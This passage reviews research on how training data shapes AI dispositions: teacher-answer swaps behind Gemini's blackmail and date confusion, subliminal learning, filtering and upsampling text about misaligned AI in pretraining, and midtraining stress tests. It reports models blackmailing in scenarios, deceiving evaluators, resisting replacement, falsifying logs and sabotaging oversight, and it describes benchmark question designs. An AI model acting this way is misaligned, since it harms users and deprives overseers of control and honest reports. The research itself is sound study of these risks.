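The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them four times, with a different set of answers each time. One set was the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. If a trait persisted across all four sets, it would have to come from the base model or the prompts.

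Date confusion and blackmail depended on the answers in the fine-tuning data. With the same student and prompts, both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and disappeared with the original Olmo answers. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student also tended to score higher when the teacher did.

Negative emotion was different. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, but which model then wrote the answers made little difference. Gemini's usual data may contain prompts that provoke frustrated answers, or Olmo's prompts may not show a model how to behave when a user keeps rejecting its work. The base model also seems to matter, because Gemini's base model expressed clearly more negative emotion than Olmo's after both had trained on Olmo's data.

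### Replacing answers and deleting them

The team then looked for which answers transmitted each trait. As a baseline, they mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random in different proportions. Date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini answers and varied more erratically.

Some groups of prompts had far more influence than their size would suggest. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Fine-tuning on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce date confusion, while the reverse mixture did not produce it. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts for which at least one answer involved role-play.

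Deleting those prompts and keeping the rest of Gemini's answers had almost no effect on either trait. The student still became confused about dates after training on the remaining 9,266 Gemini answers, even though the same answers did not cause this confusion when combined with Olmo's answers about dates.

If the examples about dates are deleted, the student responds to a document from 2026 in whatever way best fits the rest of its training data, which still consists of Gemini's answers. Replacing them gives the student hundreds of examples of an assistant that takes such dates at face value, so it doesn't have to infer a response from Gemini's other answers.

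The researchers are unsure what in the remaining answers still passes on the trait. These answers may contain mild versions of it that a filter doesn't catch. The persona selection model offers another possible explanation. On this theory, training amounts to working out what sort of assistant would have written all the examples, so the student will still doubt dates if the remaining 9,266 answers suggest an assistant that does.

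If a trait survives after an experimenter deletes some text, they can't conclude that the text had nothing to do with it, because the text may have been one of several sufficient causes. This also applies to pretraining corpora, where far more text remains that could produce the same trait. Adding documents that show a different behaviour could change a disposition even when removing documents doesn't.

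Blackmail was also easier to shift than date confusion. Almost every group of answers that the team swapped affected it. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which at least one of the two models had refused, raised the rate of blackmail. The researchers think Gemini often blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that the student picks up this readiness. If so, the student acquired a disposition that is broader than blackmail and possibly less sinister, since the scenario strongly encourages a dramatic performance.

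### Subliminal learning

Traits may also survive deletion through subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it. In the best-known example, described by Anthropic, researchers told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers also showed a much stronger preference for owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A filter that looks for mentions of a trait could not catch such a signal.

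Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, attributed it to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, a small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's, on any text, also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. In their experiments, the effect generally failed when the two models started from different weights.

Google DeepMind's researchers saw their results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. They also noted that the students did not simply copy their teachers, since the teachers showed more date confusion than the students but blackmailed less often.

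The argument from different weights now looks weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models, varying the starting weights, data order, corpus, model size and architecture. It counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, and measured how far each of those students' preference exceeded that of a matched control.

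| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and corpora | 37% | 2.5 |
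| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning between unrelated models is thus possible but usually weak, at least when the training data is written numbers. Tang and colleagues also cite two papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, a setup closer to the Gemini experiment. When Tang and colleagues trained student models on a teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written output, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

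Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a fine-tuned Qwen model named wolves in 50 percent of its answers about favourite animals when the test used the same opening instructions as the fine-tuning, but in only 13 percent when the test had no such instructions, compared with 9 percent before any fine-tuning. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

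The swaps provide a better argument against a purely subliminal explanation of date confusion. Because the trait rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, replacing a random 7 percent of them should lower it only slightly, but replacing the 7 percent that involved dates removed it. A signal present in all of Gemini's answers would not depend so heavily on a few hundred about dates. The experiment can't rule out that such a signal contributes to what remains after deletion.

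### Why Olmo doesn't blackmail

The team chose Olmo 3 for comparison because it lacked Gemini's three traits. For blackmail, though, the reason may be that Olmo is the weaker model. Blackmail in the test takes two steps, and its probability is

P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmail, given that it notices).

The second factor is the disposition of interest. If the first factor is close to zero, the blackmail rate will be too, regardless of the second. The researchers checked how often each model mentioned the opportunity for blackmail in its written reasoning. Fine-tuned Olmo almost never did, so its low blackmail rate is not evidence of restraint.

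The comparison between versions of Gemini avoids most of this problem. The version trained on Olmo answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, but when it did notice, it was the least likely to use it. So training on Olmo answers weakened the disposition in Gemini, even though Olmo is a poor reference model for this trait.

### Why the two studies find different origins

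Itzhak and colleagues trace biases mainly to the base model, while Google DeepMind traces two of its three traits mainly to fine-tuning answers. Both findings can be right, because fine-tuning probably has the most influence where its examples show the model what to do. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to teach a model how to treat an irrelevant number or a sunk cost, so the models may have kept the tendencies they already had. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, by contrast, include hundreds that involve dates. Negative emotion looks more like the cognitive biases. If Olmo's prompts seldom put the model in a frustrating conversation, the choice of teacher would make little difference and the base model would matter more.

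The two teams also varied different things. All four of Google DeepMind's main runs started from Gemini 3 Flash, so anything this base model contributed equally to them cancels out, as it does in a fine-tuning diff. Gemini's pretraining might be necessary for date confusion even though the fine-tuning answers determine whether it appears. To find out, the team would also have to fine-tune Olmo's base model on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, which their main experiment did not do. Itzhak and colleagues did change the base model, but their two datasets may have differed little in what they taught about the biases. Adding thousands of examples of people ignoring irrelevant numbers to one dataset might have made the choice of dataset matter more than the base model.

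Tracing a trait to a teacher's answers also doesn't show where the teacher got it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned to doubt dates from its fine-tuning data, or from a pretraining corpus in which almost nothing was dated 2026. The student got the trait directly from the teacher's answers, but it could still have begun in some model's pretraining.

Negative emotion is the most promising of the three traits Google DeepMind studied to look for in a pretraining corpus. One of the team's hypotheses is that a base model learns from the web what Gemini is like, and fine-tuning then trains it to identify as Gemini. A model could become gloomy this way without any gloomy examples in its fine-tuning data. The researchers doubt the simplest version of this hypothesis, because a single "Gemini" character should have made all three traits respond alike, and they didn't. It could still be true of negative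 emotion alone. But swapping fine-tuning data between Gemini and Olmo can't test it, because the two models differ in almost everything that precedes fine-tuning. A test would need two base models that differ only in their pretraining text about AI.

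## What happens when text about AI is removed from pretraining or added to it?

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained base models that differ in their training text about AI and in little else. They studied deception and power-seeking rather than gloom, but the comparison works the same way.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users would not want, for example by hiding information to avoid a shutdown. People have written a great deal about such behaviour, in science fiction, in newspapers and in research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. A model that trains on this text learns what AIs in documents usually do when they face a choice. If a developer later tells the model that it is an AI, the most probable continuation may be for it to act as those AIs do.

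The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that text predicting bad behaviour by AI helps to bring it about. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that there was already some evidence for it. He called for researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and for an AI company to then try the remedies on a large scale.

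The hypothesis assumes that a model can learn to act like a character from descriptions of the character as well as from examples of its behaviour. If many reviews in the corpus mention that the robot butler in a television series never apologises, a model asked to play the butler might not apologise either, even if the corpus contains none of the butler's lines. Researchers call this out-of-context learning.

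A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone, so it has no single set of values to measure. Tice and colleagues therefore study its "alignment prior", the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character, in this case an AI.

### How the four models differ

The main experiment compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Training one of them, including post-training, cost about $35,000.

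| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 billion tokens of web text | 50 billion tokens |
| Filtered | The same amount, but only 453.5 billion tokens are unique | The same amount, but only 46.6 billion tokens are unique |
| Misalignment-upsampled | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI | Unfiltered text plus 0.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI |
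| Alignment-upsampled | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI | Unfiltered text plus 0.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI |

The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format of the later test. The unfiltered model was pretrained in an earlier project with the same settings.

The team made the filtered corpus with a blocklist of keywords. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "LLM", were each enough to remove a document. Others counted only in pairs, so a document that mentioned a robot was removed if it also contained a word such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous". The team tested the list on 529 documents that they had labelled by hand. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed misaligned AI, or some other non-human intelligence in conflict with people, while removing less than 10 percent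 of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data.

This filter removes much more than stories about evil machines. For example, it removed a news report on a public discussion of military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The filtered model therefore has less information about AI in general, and possibly about related subjects, which complicates any comparison with other models.

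For the upsampled models, the team had six language models write 14.9 million documents (about 11 billion tokens) in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each describes an AI in a difficult situation, what it did, and how its preferences led it to reject the alternative. In one, an AI that reviews code reports a security flaw although this will bring closer scrutiny of its own work. In a matching document, the AI declares the code safe in order to avoid an audit. Such documents made up about 1 percent of the upsampled models' training tokens.

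### The questions

The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor adopt the developers' goals, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values while evaluators believe the successor follows the official specification. As in this example, the misaligned action usually has a practical benefit, such as more resources or protection from being replaced.

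Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety. The 2,671 "Articles" questions come from blogs, essays, podcasts and the AI Futures Project's takeover scenario. The synthetic documents describe the situations in these questions. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The team wrote no documents for them, so they test whether the effects extend beyond the situations in the training text.

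Small models are sensitive to wording and often pick whichever answer comes first. The team therefore asked every question in eight versions, using four layouts, each with both answer orders. For base models, they began each version with a statement that the model is an AI.

### What the text about AI changed

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models saw the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is the closest match to the wording for the base models. (A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before the conversation.)

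| Model | Articles, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, base model | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misalignment-upsampled | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Alignment-upsampled | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

The standard errors are about two points or less. They reflect only the differences between the eight versions of each question, since the team could afford just one training run per model.

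Among the base models, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the Articles questions and 18 on the Textbook questions. This is the study's most informative comparison about the effects of ordinary pretraining, because people really wrote the text that differs. The upsampled models show how far documents written for the purpose can move a model's choices.

Filtering out text about AI made a clear difference even though that text was only a background feature of the unfiltered corpus. AI Futures Project objects that a self-fulfilling prophecy usually has to be extremely salient in the training text, with little later training against it. The filtering result suggests that extreme salience isn't necessary, at least in models this small. The experiment did not test whether the effect would survive training against the behaviour.

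The synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 35 points on the Articles questions and by almost as much on the Textbook questions. Those about misbehaving AI raised it by only 6 points on the Articles questions and had no measurable effect on the others. The same kind of misaligned text had a much larger effect when the team added it late in training. So although the team found natural descriptions of well-behaved AI to be rare when they labelled documents for the filter, the weaker result can't be because the web already contains so much about dangerous AI that more adds little.

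### What a fine-tuning diff would have reported

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe but left out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a later test that used some of the same documents and included reinforcement learning.

In a fine-tuning diff, the unfiltered model's rate of picking the harmful action falls from 44.7 to 41.0 percent on the Articles questions and from 39.6 to 38.8 percent on the Textbook questions. An auditor would correctly conclude that post-training had hardly changed the model's choices, but would have little to report even though the model still picks the harmful action about 40 percent of the time.

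In the corpus comparison of two finished assistants, the one pretrained without most of the text about AI scored 9.6 points lower on the Articles questions and 13.1 points lower on the Textbook questions. The comparison reveals a disposition that the fine-tuning diff almost entirely missed, and part of that disposition probably comes from the removed text. The comparison can't explain the remaining 31 and 26 percent, which both assistants share.

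With the filtered text as D′ in the earlier notation, the interaction is 9.6 − 13.8 = −4.2 points for Articles and 13.1 − 17.9 = −4.8 points for Textbook. Post-training therefore removed a little over a quarter of the difference that pretraining had made.

A fine-tuning diff would be misleading for the alignment-upsampled model. The model's rate of misaligned choices rose from 9.2 to 12.4 percent during post-training, so the diff would show a small increase in misalignment even though the resulting assistant was the least misaligned of the four.

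The system prompt must be the same when comparing a model before and after post-training. If the auditor had tested the finished unfiltered assistant with the prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", it would have scored 33.5 percent on the Articles questions. Post-training would then seem to have lowered the rate by 11 points, although most of that drop comes from the adjectives added to the prompt.

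System prompts also provide some evidence about the mechanism. Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models with a system prompt that gave only instructions on how to answer and didn't say the model was an AI. The table compares the results on the Textbook questions.

| Model | Instructions only | "You are an AI assistant" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 29.2 | 38.8 | +9.6 |
| Filtered | 24.6 | 25.7 | +1.1 |

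The unfiltered model chose worse actions when it was told that it was an AI, but the filtered model's choices hardly changed. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, because only the unfiltered model had trained on much text about how AIs behave. A general decline in ability from the filtering would not obviously produce it. However, the hypothesis also predicts that the misalignment-upsampled model would respond most to the prompt, and it did not respond at all.

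Anthropic has seen something similar in a much larger model. In 2025 it found that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional office scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all the harmlessness training had consisted of ordinary chat, so when the model acted on its own with software tools, it fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

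The same kind of gap may explain why post-training improved the unfiltered model so little. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the safety examples used in post-training did not deal with the risks in the questions. If a developer included thousands of relevant examples, post-training might have a large effect and the pretraining corpus a small one.

### The model that trained on misbehaving AI

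The misalignment-upsampled model had the highest rate of misaligned choices of the four base models on the Articles questions, but after post-training it surprisingly made fewer than either the unfiltered or the filtered model on both sets of questions. Its rate fell by 24 points on Articles and 21 on Textbook, while the unfiltered model's rate barely changed. The difference between the two models' changes (the interaction) is about −20 points on each set, close to the figure for preference training in the experiment with 4chan text.

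Li and colleagues' explanation for toxic language could also apply here, if documents about scheming AI give the model a more distinct representation of misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues mention the parallel with toxic text when they discuss filtering, but they don't claim to have explained the result.

Two other models make this explanation less convincing. They received documents about misbehaving AI only towards the end of training, and after post-training they scored 46.8 and 47.5 percent on the Articles questions, compared with 41.0 percent for the unfiltered model. If such documents make misalignment easier to remove, they apparently do so only when they appear throughout pretraining.

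The misalignment-upsampled model's behaviour could also be due to chance. The two late models continued from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so they share its starting weights and its order of data. The misalignment-upsampled model had its own pretraining run, with the text in a different order. Even before post-training, its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The team checked the set-up and found no obvious mistake. With only one run, nobody can tell whether the model's behaviour reflects a real effect of its documents or chance.

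### Do the questions measure a disposition?

The alignment-upsampled model had trained on thousands of documents about each situation in the Articles questions, and the AI chose the aligned action in all of them. A low score on those questions could therefore reflect something like recall. Tice and colleagues accept that the similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason these documents worked better than other texts they tried.

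On the Textbook set, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent without any matching documents, which rules out simple memorisation of answers. The result is weaker evidence of a broad change in character, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on many of the same themes. A model could learn that the AI in such dilemmas always defers to its developers, and apply that only to those dilemmas.

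The team also tried text that was less like the test. One collection consisted of out-of-copyright novels with a kind AI character added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Another consisted of stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, and the team then asked the model to act as that being. Both collections worked much less well than the documents about dilemmas. The team suggests that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

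The second suggestion fits what Kutasov and colleagues found at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a Claude base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat. The stories did not involve blackmail or the other situations in their tests, but the model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers also warn against training on material close to the test. When they did this, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell, but the model did not improve on a separate audit of its behaviour.

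The letter a model picks may also reveal little about what it would do. Tice and colleagues wrote in their first draft that the rates reflect "self-report rather than propensities in realistic environments", but in the later version they wrote that the rates reflect "propensities rather than execution". The earlier wording seems safer, because a base model that picks the misaligned answer is predicting what an AI would do in such a text. That prediction is a disposition only in the sense that it would also guide the model's actions if the model had to act.

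A lack of knowledge may also affect the filtered model's scores. It had read little about AI in high-stakes situations, so it might choose the aligned answer because that answer sounds more respectable, without seeing the advantage of the other one. It also did worse than the unfiltered model on a personality test for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The team attributes this to a poor grasp of how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance.

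Stronger models also do well without any special documents. With the "AI assistant" prompt, Ai2's Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned answer on 13.6 percent of the Articles questions, almost as rarely as the alignment-upsampled model. Its post-training resembled that of the four models but included reinforcement learning, and it was much better at mathematics and other tasks. With the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time. When asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked the misaligned answer 99 percent of the time.

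Tice and colleagues take the GPT-5.2 result as confirmation that the answer key is sound, and for most questions it probably is. But the result also means that a capable model can identify what the questioner is looking for, so a low score from such a model would be weak evidence of what it does when nobody seems to be testing it. The key is also debatable for a few questions. In one, the answer counted as misaligned is to stay within assigned responsibilities instead of sharing safety information through an unauthorised channel.

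The tendency to favour one position among the answers is easier to deal with. If a model answers a share *q* of the questions by position alone, and otherwise chooses the misaligned action at rate *m*, its average over both orders is

0.5*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

A strong preference for one position pulls the score towards 50 percent. The unfiltered model had the strongest such preference, so its 45 percent may be a little too high. On most prompts, the base models chose the first answer between 40 and 60 percent of the time. A model that chose it 60 percent of the time would have *q* = 0.2, and with an underlying rate of 31 percent it would score 35 percent. That would account for 4 of the 14 points between the unfiltered and filtered models. The other 10 would need another explanation unless the unfiltered model's preference was much stronger.

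Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the study, has since called the benefit of filtering modest and the evaluation simple. He thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

### When the documents matter most

To test whether timing matters, the team also trained models with synthetic documents added only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage afterwards. The extra stage used a billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. Each schedule used about half a billion tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount in the main upsampled models. The table shows how often models made misaligned choices on the Articles questions, with the "AI assistant" prompt after post-training.

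| Documents added | Well-behaved AI, base model | Well-behaved AI, after post-training | Misbehaving AI, base model | Misbehaving AI, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (unfiltered model) | 44.7 | 41.0 | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| After midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Text about AI affects base models more strongly, in both directions, when it comes later in training. Documents about misbehaving AI added 29 points when they came at the end, compared with only 6 when they were spread over the whole of training. This is probably partly because synthetic text was concentrated in the last stage, where half of the text was about AI facing temptation.

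Post-training then undid much of the effect of the late documents, shrinking the 29 extra points to 6.5. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI at the end went from 0.9 to 14.4 percent, so the model trained on such documents throughout did slightly better. Comparing only base models would therefore exaggerate the influence of whatever text came last.

The versions that add text late are better controlled than the other corpus variants, because they share all of pretraining with the unfiltered model. They also take far less compute to train. But they can only show the effect of adding text. To find out what a model learned from text that was in its corpus from the start, researchers still have to remove that text and pretrain again.

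Filtering mattered less once the corpus contained documents about well-behaved AI. When the team added these documents throughout training, the base model scored 4.2 percent on the filtered corpus and 9.2 percent on the unfiltered one. After post-training, the scores were 10.6 and 12.4 percent. This resembles the experiment with Gemini's answers about dates, in which replacing examples changed the model far more than deleting them. The result is useful to developers because adding documents is easier than removing a tenth of the corpus. But it also makes a trait's origin harder to find, since documents that suppress a behaviour may have nothing to do with what caused it.

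### Costs, and a limit

Changing the corpus had little effect on overall ability. Across seven tests, the post-trained unfiltered model averaged 49 percent, the filtered one 48 and the alignment-upsampled one 45. Some individual tests showed larger drops. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50 percent, the unfiltered model scored 66 percent and the alignment-upsampled one 55. The misalignment-upsampled model did about as badly, at 54 percent, which suggests that the moral content of the documents did not cause the drop. The documents' style or the different order of the data could have caused both drops.

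Tice and colleagues also ran a partial version of a test proposed earlier, which was to repeat harmful fine-tuning on a model pretrained without stories of villains. They fine-tuned all four models on subtly bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus consistently prevented this. For example, after training on risky financial advice, the alignment-upsampled model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

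Since the filtered model was as vulnerable as the others, emergent misalignment apparently doesn't require much text about evil machines. Stories about human villains remained in every corpus, so they could still be a source of it. The result also shows that a model can score very low on the two-choice questions and still easily adopt a malicious persona. O'Brien reports that he and his colleagues have had modest success so far with pretraining methods to prevent this.

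### The December draft

Tice and colleagues posted an earlier draft for comments in December 2025. It used the same questions and filter as the version described above, but its upsampling used much less synthetic text, about a billion tokens, which the team added only during midtraining. They put the documents about misbehaving AI into the unfiltered corpus and those about well-behaved AI into the filtered one.

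On the Articles questions, the draft reported that the unfiltered base model made misaligned choices 41 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent with the misaligned documents and 4 percent with the aligned ones. The 4 percent figure combined the effects of removing text and adding it. To separate them, the later version also added aligned documents to the unfiltered corpus, and most of the improvement remained.

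Another conclusion held up less well. In the draft, the misalignment-upsampled model was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, scoring 60 percent against the unfiltered model's 46 percent without a system prompt. In the main experiment of the later version it was better, scoring 27 percent against 35 percent when the models received only instructions on how to answer. The later model with misaligned documents only in midtraining scored 45 percent, which was worse than the unfiltered model, as in the draft. So the direction of the effect depended either on when the misaligned documents were added or on chance in one pretraining run.

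Another reason for caution is that the unfiltered model's score after post-training fell from 46 percent in the draft to 35 percent in the later version, though its corpus had not changed. The wording of the questions or the details of post-training may have differed. The 11-point shift is larger than the 4-point difference that filtering made under the same conditions in the later version. Still, the filtered assistant in that version made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions under all four system prompts, by 4 to 13 points.

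The draft described training the finished assistants further on about 120 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice and programming questions. The unfiltered and misalignment-upsampled assistants then seemed to return to the misalignment rates of their base models, while the other two stayed aligned. Tice and colleagues concluded that post-training had only suppressed the dispositions from pretraining. If so, auditors could have used a little extra training to reveal such dispositions.

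The team then repeated the experiment with more data and a slightly different mixture, and the pattern disappeared. They added a note to the draft saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the later version, Tice and colleagues report that after 728 million tokens of further training, all the assistants' rates stayed close to what they were at the end of post-training.

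## Do the differences survive later training and larger models?

Tice and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained without reinforcement learning, so text about AI might matter less in a commercial model. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had trained a stronger model on the same synthetic documents and then trained it to reason.

OpenAI started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason, first from example answers and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have strengthened or masked the effect of the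 documents. The finished models were about equally good at science questions and competitive programming.

| Tests | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The Articles and Textbook sets | Best with aligned documents, then with none, then with misaligned ones |
| Conversations | Deceiving users, blackmail, sabotaging oversight | No consistent gap between the two document sets, and both at or above no documents |
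| Tasks for agents | Breaking rules covertly, cheating on impossible programming tasks | No significant difference on average |

The multiple-choice questions were the tests most like the documents. Even on these, the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models scored much higher.

The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of the seven conversation tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better than the other on blackmail but worse on a set of hard decisions about people's well-being. Its results on the agent tests were also mixed, as it was the best of the three models at not falsifying logs and the worst on a test about checking long documents. Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect than the documents and improved scores on every conversation test except blackmail.

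OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It tried only one kind of document, fictional dilemmas, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Adding the text earlier in pretraining might make the effect last longer. The documents could also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would lower measured misbehaviour without changing the disposition. OpenAI also did only one run of each kind. Anthropic reports that its own stories and documents about Claude's principles had a more durable effect, improving behaviour even after reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so both results could be right.

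### No documents, opposite documents or neutral ones

In OpenAI's conversation tests, the models trained with aligned documents and the models trained with misaligned documents both scored at least as high on alignment as the models trained with neither. Stories in which an AI deceives its overseers are unlikely to teach honesty directly, so any improvement probably came from something the two sets of documents share. OpenAI suggests that both sets make the subject of alignment more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour from later reinforcement learning.

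Having both references makes it possible to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the content:

topic ≈ (A + M)/2 − N

content = A − M

Suppose the score is 60 with no documents (N), 76 with aligned documents (A) and 74 with misaligned documents (M). Someone who compared A only with N would credit the aligned documents with 16 points, although the choice between good and bad examples accounts for only 2. The formula for the topic's effect is rough, because it assumes that good and bad examples move the score equally far in opposite directions.

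The choice of reference also matters for Tice and colleagues' finished assistants. Stories about misbehaving AI look beneficial compared with no documents, but harmful compared with stories about well-behaved AI.

The opposite-document reference has its own weakness, because it cancels out the effects of whatever the two sets of documents have in common. For example, both sets describe AIs with their own preferences, and if that made models more protective of themselves, A − M would not show it. A − M also does not show whether the good documents helped or the bad ones did harm.

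A model that never trained on the documents has also had less training. Researchers can control for this by training the reference model on neutral documents, the same amount of text on another subject. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic reports that link AI assistants with concern for animal welfare. They trained their reference model on similar reports about urban density. On questions about the treatment of animals, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7 percent and the reference model 44.8 percent. Extra training on policy reports can't explain this gap, since both models had it.

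Filtering experiments have the same problem in reverse, because removing text about AI removes the subject along with what the text says about it.

### When fine-tuning settles the question

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) then tested how easily such an effect breaks down, using models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining.

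The experiment used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives priority to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. A control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. After ordinary instruction training, each model was fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the dispatcher should follow the charter or choose by price.

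When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after training on the profit documents. Although the documents had contained 190 million tokens, Baines and colleagues weakened both preferences by replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then chose the charter's crew 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

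In conversation, the charter model with conflicting examples still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as the charter model without them. An auditor who only asked the models about their principles would have found no difference between them.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. The charter model and the control both learned those five rules fully. On the other two, the largest charter model complied 53 percent of the time and its control 19 percent. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. A corpus comparison after post-training is therefore more likely to show a difference in situations the post-training didn't cover.

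Whether the differences survive also depends on the post-training method. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents gave a 34-point advantage over the control after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model could reason, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

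Conflicting examples weakened the documents' influence in models from 12 to 110 billion parameters, so larger size didn't prevent this. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, so a null result in a very small model may not hold in a larger one. Most of these results come from one seed and one invented task, and a commercial developer may have better methods.

### Compassion under two kinds of training

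Training that seems unrelated to a disposition can still weaken it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B base model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 programming examples. They also tried reinforcement learning with 1,500 prompts of each kind. Another language model scored the models' answers to 30 English questions about animals.

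| Later training | Compassion score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7 |
| Fine-tuning on programming | 65.2 |
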